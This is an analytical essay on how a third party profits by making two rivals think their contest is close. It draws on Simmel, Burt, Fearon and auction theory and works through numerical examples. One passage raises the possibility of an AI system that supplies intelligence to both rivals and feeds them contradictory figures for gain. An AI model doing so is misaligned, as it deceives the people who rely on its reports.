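# How a third party can gain leverage by making two rivals think their contest is close

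## Swing players, rivals and the balance of strength

When two rivals are close in strength, a third party much weaker than either can decide which of them wins, and can demand concessions for its support. Small parties do this in parliaments where neither of two large parties has a majority, and small states have done it in disputes between large ones. Rivals seldom know exactly how close their contest is, so what they will concede depends on how close they believe it is. A third party might therefore gain by making a lopsided contest look close.

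Suppose two rivals, A with strength 60 and B with strength 40, both want a prize worth 100. A third party with strength 8 could join either of them. Assume for now that the stronger side always wins. If the third party joins B, they still lose, 48 to 60. If it joins A, A wins a contest it would have won anyway. Neither rival has any reason to pay for its help. Now suppose A comes to believe that B's strength is 56. A thinks its lead is 4 instead of 20, and that B could beat it with the third party's help, 64 to 60. B's actual strength is still 40, but A now has a reason to pay the third party to stay away from B.

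The *gap* is the difference in strength between the two rivals, and a rival's *perceived balance* is what that rival believes the gap to be. A *swing player* is a third party, weaker than either rival, that could join either side. It is *pivotal* if its choice of side can change who wins, or who is likely to win. Its *leverage* is what either rival will give it for its help, or for not helping the other. *Inflating closeness* means making a rival believe the gap is smaller than it is.

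The word "pivotal" comes from the study of voting. Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) measured a member's power by how likely the member is to be pivotal. A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to this power. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so the smallest member has as much voting power as the largest. If A, B and the third party settled their contest by majority vote, with their strengths as votes, A's 60 out of 108 would be a majority alone. B and the third party would then be what voting theorists call null players, whose presence never affects the outcome. On A's mistaken figures of 60, 56 and 8, any two would make a majority, so all three would have equal power.

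The analogy is limited because voting indices of this kind treat an alliance between A and B as no less likely than any other pairing, which is a strange assumption about rivals. They also count only whether a coalition wins or loses, whereas in most contests extra strength only improves the odds. For those contests, the useful measure is the *swing*, which is a rival's chance of winning if the third party joins it minus its chance if the third party joins the other side. A's swing is 0 at the true gap, since A wins either way, and 1 at the gap it wrongly believes in. In most real cases the swing is between 0 and 1, and how fast it grows as the gap narrows depends on how strength affects the chance of winning.

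### The third who profits

*The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (Simmel, 1902) is the classic account of this position. Georg Simmel was a German sociologist interested in how a group changes when a third member joins two others. He called the person who holds this position the *tertius gaudens*, the third who profits. He thought a mediator or an arbitrator wants to hold the group together, while the tertius uses the quarrel for his own ends. In the version closest to the running example, two parties are already hostile and each wants the third on its side, so he can set his own conditions.

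According to Simmel, how strong the third party must be depends only on how the two rivals' strengths compare with each other. It needs enough strength to tip the scale, and when the rivals are nearly equal, very little will do. Simmel explained the influence of small parliamentary parties this way, and thought the same could hold for small states when larger ones are in conflict.

The rivals don't have to be fighting openly. Latent tension is enough, because the third party can profit from the possibility that it will join one side. Simmel's example is England, which at the close of the Middle Ages stopped seeking possessions on the continent and kept a power in reserve that might go to either side. In a sixteenth-century saying, France and Spain were the scales of the European balance and England was its holder. But Simmel added that power held in reserve loses much of its effect, so a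 third party that only might act needs considerable capacity before the others respect it, which is a problem for very weak third parties. A strength of 8 could settle a battle between near equals, but it is less clear that a rival with 60 would take much notice of it in peacetime.

The third party loses its advantage if the two rivals unite, but a more limited agreement can also end it, as Simmel showed with labour disputes in English industry. Shipbuilders fought carpenters, and masons fought roofers, over which trade had the right to a given piece of work, and an employer could press any of them by threatening to give the work to another. The proposed remedy was for the unions and employers to fix a wage for each kind of work and then let the employer choose who did it. The trades would remain rivals, but the employer could no longer use one to push down the wages of the other. Rivals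 who face a swing player might similarly agree on how to measure the gap between them, even if they remain hostile.

Simmel treated the third party who starts a quarrel on purpose as a separate case, under the old heading of *divide et impera*, or divide and rule. Exaggerating how close a contest is falls somewhere between that case and the one where a third party simply benefits from an existing quarrel. The third party did not cause the quarrel, which is real, but has misled the rivals about it.

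Simmel's argument about tipping the scale concerned the rivals' actual strength. The sociologist Ronald Burt extended it to information. In *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, he uses the term "structural hole" for a weak connection between two groups. People in each group usually know that the other exists, but they attend to their own affairs, and different information circulates on each side. Someone with ties to both, a broker, controls some of what passes between them. Burt identifies this broker with Simmel's tertius and describes him strategically moving accurate, ambiguous or distorted information between his contacts. The broker can also present different beliefs to each contact. In his earlier book, *Structural Holes* (1992), Burt argued that the essential tension is uncertainty rather than hostility, so the contacts need not be enemies.

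Being able to tell each rival something different helps a third party a good deal in making the contest look closer than it is. Each rival knows its own strength, or at least knows it far better than an outsider does, so telling A that it is weak would achieve little. To convince A that the gap is only 4, the third party has to exaggerate B's strength, and to convince B of the same thing, it has to understate A's.

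| | A's strength | B's strength | Gap | B plus the third party | Winner if the third party joins B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True balance | 60 | 40 | 20 | 48 | A |
| What A must believe | 60 | 56 | 4 | 64 | B |
| What B must believe | 44 | 40 | 4 | 48 | B |

These two stories contradict each other. If A showed its version to B, B would see its own strength given as 56 and know the figure was wrong. A third party that wants to fool both rivals therefore needs them not to compare what they were told. Burt's chapter also describes the opposing view of the sociologist James Coleman, who stressed closure, where everyone in a network has ties to everyone else. In such a network, misconduct rarely escapes notice and the members can punish it together. Rivals tend to have little closure.

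None of this shows that brokers usually deceive. Burt's data, from managers in five study populations, relate the shape of a manager's network to performance, so they are evidence about the value of the position, not about how honestly people use it. *How Do Brokers Broker?*, an analysis of email among the employees of one medium-sized organisation, with a replication, found that some brokers stood between the parties and passed information along. Those who brokered through long-term ties were more likely than people in dense networks to put the two parties directly in touch. How people use the position seems to depend partly on how long they expect to know each other.

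### True leverage and believed leverage

True leverage is what the rivals would give the third party if they knew the real gap in strength between them. Believed leverage is what they will give based on the gap they perceive, and it is the only kind that earns the third party money. In the running example, true leverage is zero, while believed leverage is whatever A will pay to avoid a defeat that would not have happened anyway.

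Hobbes wrote in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651) that "Reputation of power, is Power", because it attracts the support of people who need protection. In his case the reputation becomes true, since the supporters add real strength. Being thought pivotal brings a swing player offers, but it does not raise the player's strength from 8 to 20, though it might begin to if the payment comes as weapons or territory. If the fight happens, A beats B and the third party together, 60 to 48, and everyone can see that the third party's help made no difference to the outcome. Because leverage based on a false belief lasts only until somebody tests it, it favours a third party who takes payment early, or one whose clients settle and never find out.

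The third party can earn some income even if only one rival is mistaken. If only A wrongly thinks the contest is close, A will pay to keep the third party neutral, while B, who knows it would lose even with help, offers nothing. If both rivals are mistaken, they bid against each other.

Rivals can also make the opposite error and fail to realise that they are nearly level. The third party then has real leverage, but neither rival is offering anything for its support. It would gain by truthfully pointing out that the contest is close. A swing player therefore has a reason to call the contest close whether or not it is, so a rival who notices this motive learns very little about how close the contest is.

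### Why rivals settle, and why they misjudge each other

The rivals discussed so far have simply fought, but most rivals don't, and the standard explanation is that fighting is destructive. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), set out the version of this idea that most later work builds on. Fearon thought that most explanations of war had skipped a step, because they showed only that each side hoped to gain by fighting. War destroys things, so some division of the prize should leave both sides better off than a war would, and the puzzle is why they fail to find it.

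Let the whole prize count as 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let each side's cost of fighting be *c*, measured as a share of the prize. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Suppose the stronger side does not always win, and A, with 60 of the rivals' combined strength of 100, has a 0.6 chance of winning. Suppose also that fighting costs each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will accept any settlement that gives A less than 0.7. The settlements that both rivals prefer to fighting, those that give A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize, form the *bargaining range*. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs, because that is what the rivals save by not fighting.

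Fearon needed three assumptions for this. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if the rivals estimate it differently. Neither rival can prefer a coin toss for everything to a certain half. And the prize must be divisible, which he thought was usually true because states can add side payments or link one dispute to another. The costs of fighting also reflect how much each side cares about the prize, so a rival with little to gain from winning has, in effect, a high cost. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in widely used textbooks this way of thinking has displaced the older view of war as a pursuit of victory, although they count doubts about leaders' rationality as the major challenge to it.

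The basic model has two players. A third party can affect the outcome by joining a side, which changes *p*, or by changing what the rivals believe *p* to be. By exaggerating how close the contest is, it tries to change those beliefs, which can affect whether the rivals settle and on what terms.

Fearon traced two causes of war to wrong beliefs that rivals hold because they lack information. They may disagree about their relative power, or one may misjudge how willing the other is to fight. In his example, two parties dispute $100 and war costs each of them $20. If, at the extreme, both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Even when the two agree about their relative strength, a rival that underrates the other's resolve may demand too much.

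Both causes depend on *private information*, which one party knows and another cannot observe. Fearon's list includes military capabilities, strategy and tactics, a population's readiness to endure a long war, and the intentions of third states, which would include a swing player's own plans. He allowed that patriotic feeling or the difficulty of forecasting a war could also make two governments disagree. But he argued that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so only private information could make such parties disagree.

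Private information is still not a complete explanation, because the rivals could tell each other what they know. Both would gain from avoiding the war, but each also wants a better deal. A rival can get one by exaggerating its strength or resolve, and sometimes it does better to hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. The other side knows this and discounts what it hears. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster and took little notice.

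The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows the same problem with strength. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own relatively untested army. According to Fearon, Japan could not have used this knowledge to talk the Russians into concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it meant to win would have made winning harder.

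These incentives only partly align. A wants B to think the gap between them is large, while B, the weaker rival, and the third party both want A to overestimate B's strength. So when A hears from two sources that B is catching up, it should ask whether both benefit from its believing them.

Rivals who can't believe each other's claims about strength also have a use for reports from someone who has seen both. An outsider with access can know more about one rival than the other rival does, and can then choose what to pass on. Fearon notes that most European observers in 1904 shared Russia's low opinion of Japan, and that the main exception was Britain, whose recent alliance with Japan had given it a better view. Lake and Wan argue that if the countries themselves cannot learn each other's private information, outside observers can't either, but that seems too strong as a general rule.

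How much does such an outsider gain from a false belief that the contest is close, and does the gain rise steadily as the contest seems closer or only when it seems almost even? The rivals might not believe a bare statement that the contest is close, because it looks like *cheap talk*, a message that anyone can send without penalty and nobody can verify. They might reasonably give more weight to a swing player who called the contest lopsided, since that would be a *report against interest*, one that lowers the sender's own leverage. An AI system that supplied intelligence to both rivals would be closer to Burt's broker than to Simmel's England, with little strength of its own but some control over what each side believes about the other. Could it exploit such a false belief, and would it have any reason to?

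## What perceived closeness is worth to the third party

A rival should pay the third party at most the value of the prize multiplied by the swing, which is how much the third party's choice of side changes that rival's chance of winning. If A thinks this choice would move its chance from 30% to 90%, the swing is 0.6, and A should pay up to 60 for a prize worth 100. This limit depends on how large A believes the gap between the rivals is, even if A is wrong.

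In many contests the chance of winning depends on how far one side leads the other. Write *P*(*g*) for A's chance when its side leads by *g*. The third party's strength of 8 adds to A's lead if it joins A and cuts it if it joins B. At a believed gap of *g*, then,

A's highest price = 100 × [*P*(*g* + 8) − *P*(*g* − 8)].

The most B would offer is the same if B believes the gap is the same size, because any drop in A's chance of winning raises B's chance by the same amount. The formula gives the maximum, and the third party may have to accept less. It also assumes that the rivals will fight it out, whereas rivals who expect to settle would base their offers on how the third party affects the terms.

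### Three kinds of contest

In economics, a contest success function is a rule that turns strength into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the main versions. The value of exaggerating how close the contest is depends heavily on which one applies.

In the simplest contest the stronger side always wins. Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat work like this, as Hirshleifer points out, and so do auctions where the highest bidder takes everything. A would then pay nothing at the true gap of 20. Once A believes the gap is below 8, it thinks it will win with the third party and lose against it, so the price jumps to 100. Shrinking the believed gap from 20 to 9, or from 7 to 1, doesn't change the price. A third party with a strength of 2 could also charge 100, but only if it persuaded A that the gap was below 2.

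The third party can earn something just by making A suspect that the gap is below 8. If A sees a 30% chance of this, it also sees a 30% chance that the third party's choice decides the contest, so it should pay up to 30.

The second kind of contest leaves room for luck. A bigger lead improves the odds without settling the matter, and a convenient formula for this is

*P*(*g*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/5)).

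Two equal sides each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 5 gives 73% and a lead of 20 gives 98%. If A truly leads by 20, the third party's help would raise that lead to 28 and A's chance to 99.6%. If the third party joined B instead, A's lead would fall to 12 and its chance to 91.7%. The difference is about 8 percentage points, so A would pay up to 8 for the third party's support. If A believes it leads by only 4, it expects a 91.7% chance with the third party on its side and 31.0% with the third party on B's, so it would pay up to 61.

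The price rises unevenly between those two points. It goes from 8 to 16 as the believed gap falls from 20 to 16, then to 29 at a gap of 12, 46 at 8 and 61 at 4. A believed tie adds only 5 more. The price rises fastest when the believed gap is about as large as the third party's own strength, because the third party could then make the two sides equal by joining the weaker one. A moderate exaggeration of closeness therefore earns most of the money. Halving the believed gap to 10 lifts the price from 8 to 37, and the third party has little reason to push the gap below 4.

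In the third kind of contest, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. A's chance is 68/108 if the third party joins A and 60/108 if it joins B, a swing of 8/108, or about 0.07. If the rivals' strengths were 52 and 48 instead, A's chances would be 60/108 and 52/108, and the swing would still be 8/108. The third party gains nothing by making the contest look closer, because each unit of strength adds the same amount to a side's chance however close the rivals are.

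| Highest price, by believed gap | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side always wins | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance depends on the lead, with some luck | 8 | 37 | 61 | 66 |
| Chance equals share of total strength (total fixed at 108) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under the share rule, the tactic would backfire slightly with A. Telling A that B's strength is 56 raises the total to 124, so the third party's 8 becomes a smaller share and the price falls from 7.4 to 6.5. Understating A's strength to B lowers the total to 92 and raises the price to 8.7. Both changes are small compared with the risk of telling the rivals contradictory stories.

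Exaggerating closeness therefore benefits the third party only where small margins decide the contest. Even when the outcome depends on the lead, small margins may not decide it if enough luck is involved. If the 5 in the formula were 20, a lead of 20 would give A only a 73% chance. The price would be 16 at a gap of 20 and 20 at a gap of 4, so making a gap of 20 look like 4 would earn the third party only 4 more.

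### How often small margins decide

Hirshleifer thought that in war a side gains enormously when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. He expected the share rule and similar rules to fit idealised battles, with a uniform battlefield and full information. He expected rules based on the lead to fit messier battles, where the losers can find refuge and the winners tire. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, also draws on accounts of military practice to argue that extra troops should bring increasing returns while a side is outnumbered and diminishing returns once it is ahead. The most popular formula, which uses the ratio of the two forces, does not have this property.

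The share rule is popular largely because it is convenient. Economists have used rules based on the lead less often because many standard models then have no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one definite choice, according to *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011). Political scientists also use the share rule. For example, *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) gives each state in a three-player war a chance of winning equal to its share of the capabilities. A swing player in such a model would gain almost nothing from exaggerating closeness, but this follows from the formula and is not a finding about wars.

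In a more general version of the share rule, each side's strength is first raised to a power. With a power of 2, A's 60 against B's 40 becomes 3,600 against 1,600, and A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 69%. Small leads count for more as the power grows, until the stronger side always wins, while a power near zero gives each side a chance close to 50%. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated the power at about 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. Hwang concluded that a slight superiority brought a tremendous advantage only in the Second World War data.

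In the running example, these estimates are discouraging for the third party. With a power of 0.70, convincing A that B has 56 lowers A's highest price from 5.3 to 4.5. With a power of 3.42, the same claim raises it from 18 to 22, and telling B a matching story raises B's price from 18 to 28. Both gains are far smaller than the rise from 8 to 61. When the rivals are nearly level, the formula behind that rise is about three times as sensitive to small leads as the Second World War estimate. A war may be more decisive than any one of its battles, because some of the luck averages out over many battles, but 61 still shouldn't be treated as a typical price.

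Troop numbers may also matter less than leadership and morale. Jia and Skaperdas, who found little empirical work on these questions, describe a study by Rotte and Schmidt (2002) of battles since 1600. Raising the attacker's force ratio by one was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in its chance of success, compared with 45 for a one-point advantage in leadership and 27 for a one-point advantage in morale. The historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won, which may have biased their scores. Even so, the figures suggest that a third party that only adds troops may affect the outcome less than its headcount implies. They also suggest that it could make B look stronger by praising B's generals, since A would find their quality harder to check than the number of B's tanks.

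Rivals who rely on standard measures may not know how close their contest is. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the usual measure of relative military power is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. They used machine learning to build a far better predictor from the same data, which shows that the usual measure made poor use of it. A third party with a better forecast than the rivals would have something valuable to sell them, and some room to distort it.

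Parliamentary votes come closest to the contest where the stronger side always wins, since a margin of one vote can decide them. But anyone can count the seats, so a small party can't easily convince a majority bloc that it lacks a majority. The tactic needs strength to be both hidden and decisive. Two companies preparing sealed bids for the same target meet these conditions better than most armies or parliaments do, because neither company knows what the other can afford and the higher bid wins.

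### What happens if a rival refuses to pay

The swing is the difference in value between having the third party as an ally and having it as an enemy. If the third party would stay neutral when a rival refuses to pay, its help is worth less to that rival. For A, the swing is the sum of the value of help over neutrality, 100 × [*P*(*g* + 8) − *P*(*g*)], and the value of neutrality over hostility, 100 × [*P*(*g*) − *P*(*g* − 8)]. For B the two amounts are reversed, because helping A means opposing B.

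| Highest price, where the lead matters with some luck | Gap of 20 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, for help instead of neutrality | 1 | 23 |
| A, for neutrality instead of hostility | 7 | 38 |
| B, for help instead of neutrality | 7 | 38 |
| B, for neutrality instead of hostility | 1 | 23 |

A is already ahead, so the third party's help would add little, but the same help given to B would threaten A's lead. B has more to gain from help, which would bring it past A, and less to fear from A getting stronger. In the contest where the stronger side always wins, at a believed gap of 4, A would pay 100 for neutrality and nothing for help, since it expects to win if the third party stays away. B would pay 100 for help and nothing for neutrality.

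How much the third party gains by making the contest look closer therefore depends on which rival it is dealing with. Suppose it stays neutral when a rival refuses its offer. If the rivals come to believe the gap is 4 rather than 20, it can charge A about 21 more for its help and B about 31 more. A third party that wants A's money does better selling neutrality, but A will pay for that only if it fears the third party would otherwise join B.

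### Auctions and threats

Suppose the third party offers its support to whichever rival bids more. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) studies auctions in which a bidder suffers if a particular competitor wins. It opens with the French food group BSN, which fought Italy's Agnelli group for control of the mineral-water company Perrier and then proposed a deal that would give Perrier to Nestlé. Nestlé was also a powerful rival, but BSN's boss feared the Agnellis more. The amount a bidder will pay in such an auction includes both its gain from the prize and the loss it would suffer if the feared competitor won. For A at a believed gap of 4, the gain from help is 23 and the loss from hostility is 38, which add up to the full swing of 61.

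Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that when there are two bidders, the winner pays at least what the loser was willing to pay. The price therefore depends on the bidder who is less convinced that the contest is close. If both rivals believe that the gap is 4, they bid each other up to 61. If A believes this but B knows that the gap is 20, B drops out at 8, and A gets the third party's support for just over 8. The third party would have earned as much by telling the truth, so to gain from deception in an open auction it has to mislead both rivals.

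A third party that has fooled only A could still gain from it if the bids are sealed. The proof assumes that each bidder knows what the other would pay. If A thinks that B also believes the gap is 4, A expects B to bid about 61 and will bid about that much itself, though B would actually bid at most 8. In an open auction, A would see B drop out early and might wonder why a rival with a good chance of winning the contest cared so little about getting help.

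A threat doesn't require a second bidder. The third party tells A that it will join B unless A pays. The most A will pay then depends only on A's own beliefs, and at a gap of 4 it is 38 for neutrality or 61 for active support. It doesn't matter whether B knows the truth or even knows that the conversation took place.

This works only if A thinks the third party would carry out the threat, and the third party would have little reason to. At the true gap of 20, B would still lose about 92% of the time even with the third party's help. If B knows this, it would pay at most 7, and the third party would make an enemy of A, the probable winner. But A believes that B is close behind and would pay up to 38 for help, so it can easily imagine the third party siding with B. The false belief gives A more to fear from the threat and more reason to believe it.

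### Collecting from those who receive nothing

A seller with this kind of power can charge several parties at once, including some that pay only to prevent a sale. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles, when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these weapons but were very worried that another country might get them. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began dismantling the arsenal. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling and $200 million more from President Clinton, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debts. The paper's second case is China, which agreed not to sell two types of missile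 to Arab countries in return for the United States lifting an embargo on satellite exports to China.

In their model, a seller has one indivisible good and faces several possible buyers. Each buyer values the good and would suffer some harm if another buyer got it, with the amount of harm depending on which buyer that was. Staying away from the sale doesn't protect a buyer from this harm. The seller can't make a buyer that refuses to take part pay or accept the good, but it can announce in advance what will happen if someone refuses.

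The best announcement runs roughly as follows. If one buyer refuses to take part, the seller will let the good go to the competitor whom that buyer fears most. If everyone takes part, the seller compares each buyer's value with the total harm that a sale to that buyer would do to the others. Where the harm is greater in every case, it sells to nobody and charges each buyer the amount of its worst fear. Otherwise it sells to the buyer whose value exceeds the harm by the most, and it can still charge the others if the sale spares them something worse. Taking part is then each buyer's best choice whatever the rest do. The seller's income, apart from a token discount that makes taking part strictly better than refusing, is

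the sum of the buyers' worst fears + the largest excess of value over harm, if there is one.

Jehiel and colleagues proved that when everyone knows the values and harms, no other procedure available to the seller can earn more. Much of this still holds when buyers have private information about those values and harms. In one of their examples, even buyers with no chance of getting the good have to pay. The seller also sets a higher minimum price than it would in an ordinary auction, because selling less often lets it charge more to buyers who leave with nothing.

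A swing player can sell its support or its neutrality. When the rivals believe the gap is 4, A expects to lose 38 if the third party joins B, and B expects to lose 23 if it joins A. The third party can stay neutral and collect both amounts, 61 in all. Selling its support to either rival would also bring in 61, because whatever one rival gains from the third party, the other loses. Neutrality is the better thing to sell if joining the fight would harm the third party at all. At the true gap of 20, the same scheme would bring in about 7 from A and 1 from B.

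If only A is misled, the third party collects 38 from A and about 1 from B for staying neutral, far more than the 8 or so it could expect from an open auction. In the Ukrainian and Chinese cases, the buyers' fears were reasonable, so nobody had to deceive them. But payments in the model depend only on what the buyers fear, so the third party would earn just as much if those fears were mistaken.

Ukraine is weaker evidence for the theory than it first looks. One estimate put the cost of maintaining a working nuclear arsenal at more than $5 billion a year, so Ukraine had good reasons to give it up anyway. Some of the American money was also meant to pay for dismantling the arsenal, not just to reward restraint. The case shows that large states will pay a weaker one not to deal with others, but not that they paid anything close to the value of what they most feared losing.

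The rivals could save money if both refused to pay. Jehiel and colleagues found that such a pact is unstable if the buyers can't compensate one another, because once the others have refused, any one buyer can get the good cheaply. If they can make side payments, they can usually find an agreement that benefits them all, although a seller who expects this can offer terms that tempt some of them to break it. At a believed gap of 4, A and B would save a total of 61 by keeping the third party out, which leaves plenty to share. But they would have to trust each other enough to arrange it, and rivals who talk that freely might also discover that the third party had given them different figures.

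The scheme also depends heavily on the seller keeping its word. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes commitment as critical to the result, and Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that a seller may not want to carry out its threats. Ukraine could make its promise believable by destroying the missiles. But a swing player that sells its neutrality still has its strength of 8 afterwards, so it could take A's 38 and then offer itself to B, or ask A for more the following year. A would be wise to pay in instalments for as long as the third party stays neutral. Instalments would suit an honest swing player, but one that had invented the close contest would run the risk, before each payment, of A finding out that B's strength was only 40.

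## What a false picture of the balance does to bargaining between the rivals

A false belief about the balance changes what a rival will accept from its opponent, as well as what it will give the third party. The same lie can get the weaker rival a far better deal than its strength justifies or prevent a deal entirely, depending on who believes it.

The basic bargaining model used a single figure for A's chance of winning, but the rivals may disagree about it. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let *p*<sub>B</sub> be B's estimate of that same chance, A's. If fighting costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, A insists on at least *p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> of the prize, and B will let A have at most *p*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A deal is possible only if

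*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Rivals who disagree about their chances of winning can still settle as long as the disagreement is no bigger than the total cost of fighting. With costs of 0.1 each, they can settle even if A rates its chances up to 20 percentage points higher than B does. This holds whichever of them is right.

In the contest where the lead matters but luck plays some part, A's true chance of beating B is 0.98. It would be 0.69 if the gap were only 4. The prize is worth 100, and we assume for now that the third party stays out of any fighting. There are four possibilities.

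| Who believes the gap is 4 | A insists on at least | B will give A at most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88 | 100 | A gets 88 to 100 |
| Only B | 88 | 79 | War |
| Only A | 59 | 100 | A gets 59 to 100 |
| Both | 59 | 79 | A gets 59 to 79 |

When both rivals know the true balance of power, B can still hope to keep as much as 12, although it would almost certainly lose a war. A avoids its own war costs by not fighting, which gives B bargaining power. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that this holds even for a side that is sure to lose.

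If only B believes the lie, the rivals' estimates differ by 29 points, more than the 20 they would lose between them by fighting. B will offer A at most 79, but A expects 88 from fighting, so they fight. B does worst, with an expected result of −8, because it has a 2% chance of winning the prize and loses 10 by fighting.

If only A believes the lie, the rivals have plenty of room for a deal, but splitting the difference would give A about 80, compared with 94 if both knew the truth. B could hold out for more if it had worked out what A believed. If both believe the lie, splitting the difference gives A 69, so A needlessly gives up 25, plus anything it pays the third party.

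### Who would correct the mistake

B gains from A's mistake and has no reason to correct it. A wants to correct B's mistake, because the alternative is a war that harms both of them, but telling B that it is strong isn't enough. A would make the same claim if it were weak, which is the problem Fearon described.

A could try to prove its strength by making a demand that a weaker rival wouldn't dare to make. *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu 2022) works out the risk of war this creates. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that each side would lose 10 by fighting, and that A's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.6, but only A knows which. A strong A demands 90 and a weak A asks for 70. B has to refuse the higher demand half the time for it to prove that A is strong. A weak A that bluffed would then get 90 half the time and a war worth 50 the other half, which averages 70,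 the same as it would get without bluffing. But a strong A that makes the higher demand also ends up at war half the time. In general, the risk of war is the difference between the two chances of winning, divided by that difference plus the share of the prize that the two sides together would lose by fighting. A third party that widens the range of strengths B thinks possible therefore also raises the risk of war that a strong A must accept to prove its strength.

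The third party doesn't have to mislead B this much. If it told B that the gap was 7 instead of 4, B would let A have up to 90, and a narrow deal would still be possible. B would still pay up to 50 for the third party's support, compared with 61 at a gap of 4. The deal becomes impossible once B believes the gap is below about 6.4. So a third party that wanted to avoid a war could keep B's estimate just above that point and give up fairly little income, provided it knew the rivals' costs of fighting well enough to judge where that point was.

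The danger also depends on the type of contest. Where a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, A's true chance is 0.60. Telling B that A's strength is only 44 lowers B's estimate of that chance to 0.52, and an 8-point disagreement doesn't prevent a deal. Exaggerating closeness also gained the third party almost nothing in this type of contest. The lie is most likely to start a war in the contests where the third party gains the most from it.

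### Two reports that cannot both be true

To mislead both rivals, the third party has to give them contradictory figures, telling A that B has 56 and B that A has 44. Bargaining may not expose the contradiction unless the rivals discuss these figures. A asks for about 69 and B expects to concede about that much, so each finds the other's position reasonable and may even take it as confirmation of what the third party said. If only B believes the lie, however, something looks wrong, because A refuses terms that a rival with 44 should have been glad to get.

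The order of the two lies matters as well. If the third party deceives A first, A is too generous at first, and neither rival has a reason to fight. If it deceives B first, B hardens its position while A still knows the truth, and a war might begin before the third party has spoken to A. A doesn't have to believe the full exaggeration, because once B thinks the gap is 4, a deal is possible as long as A thinks it is no more than about 10.

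By the same reasoning, a deal can fail if only one rival discovers the lie. Suppose both rivals believe that the gap is 4, but A's intelligence service then finds out that B has only 40. A now wants 88 while B still offers at most 79, so they can no longer reach a deal. If B had instead learned A's real strength, it would have become more willing to concede. Before raising its demands, a rival in A's position that discovers the lie would do well to consider how B can learn the truth too.

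The report can lead B into war even if B thinks it is more likely false than true. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) uses a standard model in which one side makes a single offer to an opponent whose strength it doesn't know, and the opponent either accepts or fights. If B makes the offer, it can give A 88, which A will accept whether it is strong or weak, and keep 12. Or it can offer 59, which A will accept only if its strength really is 44, as reported. B then keeps 41 if the report is true and can expect −8 from a war if it is false. The low offer has the higher expected payoff whenever B thinks there is more than a 41% chance that the report is true. A's strength is actually 60, so if B makes the low offer, A refuses and they fight.

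A faces a similar choice when it makes the offer. It can offer B nothing, or offer 21, which would satisfy a B with 56. Offering 21 is better for A if it thinks the chance that B has 56 is above 51%. The real B has 40 and would accept either offer, so there is no war. In this model, the report gets B nothing if it raises A's estimate of the chance that B has 56 from 10% to 50%, but gets B 21 if it raises the estimate past 51%.

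### What the third party wants

A third party can have leverage without a war, because its choice of side changes what each rival could expect from fighting and therefore what each will accept in a settlement. Suppose that both rivals believe the gap is 4, keep the same costs and split the difference. A would get about 91 in a settlement with the third party on its side, and about 31 with the third party on B's side. A should therefore be willing to give as much as 60 for its support, even if A is sure there will be no war. At the true gap, the two settlements would give A about 95 and 91, so the support is worth only 4.

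But this leverage lasts only until the rivals sign. Afterwards neither needs the third party's strength of 8, unless one expects to need help defending the agreement. A third party that sells its alignment should insist on payment before the signing, or try to keep the negotiations going. It could prolong them by leaving the rivals with estimates so far apart that a deal is barely possible, but a small mistake would cause a war.

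A settlement based on a false balance might not last anyway. Suppose A has signed for 69 and then learns that B has only 40. A would expect 88 from a war, or 82 if the third party joined B, so it has a reason to reopen the agreement either way. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, compare this with buying a used car. A buyer who finds out that the car is bad has no recourse without a warranty, but a state that regrets an agreement can go back to war. The agreement could become safer over time if what B received, such as territory or factories, made B stronger.

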